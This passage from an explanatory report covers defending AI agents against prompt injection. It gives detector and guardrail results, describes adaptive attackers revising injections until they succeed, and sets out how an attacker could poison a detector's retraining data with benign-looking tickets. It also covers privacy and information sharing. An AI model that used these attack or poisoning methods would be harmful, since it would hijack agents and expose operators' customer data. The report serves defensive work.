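OpenAI then trains the agent to resist the attacks that work, and uses them to improve monitoring and other safeguards. It can also draw on techniques it sees outside attackers use. The company reports new types of attack that its human testers had not found, and says it gave all Atlas users a retrained version. But it publishes no success rates from before and after the update, so outsiders cannot judge how much the agent improved. OpenAI expects that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved, and Google likewise treats defending Workspace as continuous work.

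The Sangfor guardrail, a product in use, received six updates between April and June 2026 to address three new jailbreak techniques and three new kinds of harmful content. The scores below are F1 on separate test sets, drawn mostly from customers' traffic.

| New threat | Original version | After its own update | After all six updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
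| Misinformation about territory | 21.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Misinformation about physical harm | 61.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Mathematical symbols | 58.0 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

Ming and colleagues report that an update took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand. The software handled fourteen of fifteen new threats in two months and referred the other to people because it was an attack in a language with little training data. The guardrail scored between 92 and 97 on published jailbreak methods that it had not trained on, so it had learned more than the texts in Sangfor's traffic.

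Sangfor made these measurements itself, and its system handles single requests or exchanges, not agents that read documents. In the two cases with published false-positive rates, the updated guardrail flagged 1.5 and 1.7 per cent of harmless texts. Those rates are good on a balanced test, but they would give the hypothetical operator at least 3,000 false halts a day.

Chen and colleagues' detector for web pages addresses a problem closer to a support agent's. They trained a small model on 29,500 pairs of attacked and clean pages and tested it on 9,175 others. On HTML pages, it reached an F1 of 98.3 and flagged 1.35 per cent of the clean ones. GPT-6 Astra, the best general model in the test, had an F1 of 91.6 and flagged 14.3 per cent. The small detector cost about $0.18 per thousand pages, compared with at least $18.95 for the frontier models. For an operator with enough examples, training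 a small detector is a better use of money than prompting a large model. But the small detector flagged 5.8 to 7.4 per cent of clean pages when they were converted to plainer formats, so it needs testing on the exact format the agent reads.

### Attackers who adapt

All these results measure attacks that stay the same during the test or change only in ways the researchers chose beforehand. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using attacks adapted to each defence. The attacks came from automated searches and a public contest with more than 500 participants, and they succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences. Most of the twelve had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues conclude that testing against a fixed set of known attacks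 gives a misleading picture of a defence's strength.

Later work by Chen and colleagues supports this. They tested injections from their collection against seven models on 1,024 tasks. As originally written, the injections succeeded on 0.5 to 4 per cent of tasks. An automated attacker then made up to 64 attempts at each task, revising the text after every failure. The success rate rose to 31 per cent against Claude Sonnet 5, 65 per cent against GPT-5.5, and between 79 and 95 per cent against the other five. When the attacker needed the agent to change something, such as a file or a message, the rate was 8 per cent against Claude Sonnet 5 and 29 per cent against GPT-5.5. The study did not test the newest flagship models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

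*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites another study that bypassed all eight indirect-injection defences it tested. It adds that such testing of web agents remains limited. No detector has a published record of withstanding a determined attacker for long.

Old attacks are worth collecting because most injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web reused a few templates. A detector trained on past examples would probably stop a large share of the injections an ordinary operator receives. Against an attacker who targets one company and can keep trying, it only increases the number of attempts needed, so limits on what the agent can do have to prevent the damage.

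The number of attempts depends partly on what the attacker can see. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the program that revised the attacks could study what the agent had done. The stranger who files a ticket sees much less, unless an email arrives. The operator can limit what the stranger learns by sending the same plain reply whether or not the detector fired, and by capping the number of tickets one sender can file.

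Operators can also run adaptive attacks on their own systems. A language model revises each stored attack until it gets past the detector and hijacks a test agent whose tools are fake. The operator records how many attempts this takes before and after an update. If the median rises from 5 to 40, the update has made attacks harder, even though every one still succeeds eventually. The operator then adds each successful revision to the corpus, on the same side of the split as the attack it came from.

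### Poisoned examples

An attacker who knows that the operator retrains its detector on past incidents can try to corrupt the training data. Suppose the attacker files 80 tickets that each contain the phrase "autumn service notice" and tell automated assistants to reply politely. The detector flags them, a reviewer sees nothing dangerous, and all 80 are added to the training data as false alarms. After the next retraining, the detector may give a lower score to any text containing that phrase, including an injected request for the customer list.

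A clear labelling rule prevents much of this. If the rule defines an attack as any outside text that tries to direct the agent, however mild the request, the 80 tickets are attacks. The operator should also limit how many examples one sender can contribute, and require a second reviewer's approval before a halt is used as a harmless example. A tenant's complaint about a false alarm should prompt a review but not decide the label.

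A simple test can find some poisoned phrases. The operator lists the phrases that are unusually common in the newest harmless examples, inserts each into 200 stored attacks, and compares the detector's scores with and without it. If inserting "autumn service notice" reduces recall from 90 to 40 per cent, the new examples need to be reviewed before the update is deployed.

Ming and colleagues require a person to confirm every new threat before the software generates data, partly because this makes the process hard to poison. That is plausible, but they report no test of it. They also retrain from the original base model each time, which is useful because a bad batch no longer affects the model once the operator removes it and retrains. This works only if the operator knows who supplied each example. The Coalition also considers it essential to track which user inputs enter training data.

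The corpus is also full of text written to hijack language models. A model that generates variants therefore needs the same isolation as an assistant that reads the logs, and the operator should keep the corpus out of its own assistants' search index.

### Using one tenant's attack to protect another

The stranger could send ticket 4471 to every other tenant, so they would benefit from a detector updated using it. But the ticket came from the furniture company's system, and the tickets around it contain details of the company's customers. The GDPR generally allows a processor to use personal data only on the controller's instructions. The contract should therefore specify whether the operator may use incident data to improve a shared detector, and the "permitted use" field should record the answer for each example.

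The operator usually needs only the attacker's paragraph. It can place that paragraph among invented tickets, much as Chen and colleagues rebuilt the pages around real injections, and leave out the furniture company's customer data. The operator still needs to check the paragraph itself, because the attacker may have copied a real customer's name into it.

A shared detector normally returns only a score, so it is less likely than a shared memory to reveal private text, but some risk remains. The Coalition lists attacks that use a model's responses to infer whether a particular record was in its training data, and precise scores would make these attacks easier. The operator should show tenants the verdict without the score, which also gives attackers less information.

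If a tenant refuses to share its examples, the operator can still use them to set that tenant's own threshold or to test updates for that tenant alone. When a tenant leaves or withdraws permission, the operator deletes its examples and leaves them out of the next retraining. Contracts should specify how soon that retraining will happen, since the detector in use until then will have been trained on the deleted examples.

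### Sharing examples outside the company

The Coalition recommends sharing anonymised descriptions of attackers' methods, taking part in information-sharing groups and submitting cases to MITRE ATLAS. The US non-profit MITRE runs ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems organised by tactic and technique. A submission about the furniture company could describe how a public complaint form led to a false memory entry and an email of customer records, without naming the company or reproducing the ticket.

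Exact details are more useful to other operators but go out of date sooner. The operator should share the stranger's email address and refund account privately, in a machine-readable format, with companies that might receive the same ticket that week. It should first check that the account does not belong to another victim. Public reports should leave out the detector's thresholds, its scores and the attacks it still misses, because attackers read those reports too.

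Publishing full attack texts helps researchers but carries some risk. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that others could misuse the real injections in their collection, while Ming and colleagues have published nine test sets built from new threats. A published text can also end up in the training data of a later commercial detector, which will then score well on that text without being any better at catching new attacks. The operator should therefore keep some recent incidents private and use them to test any detector it considers buying.
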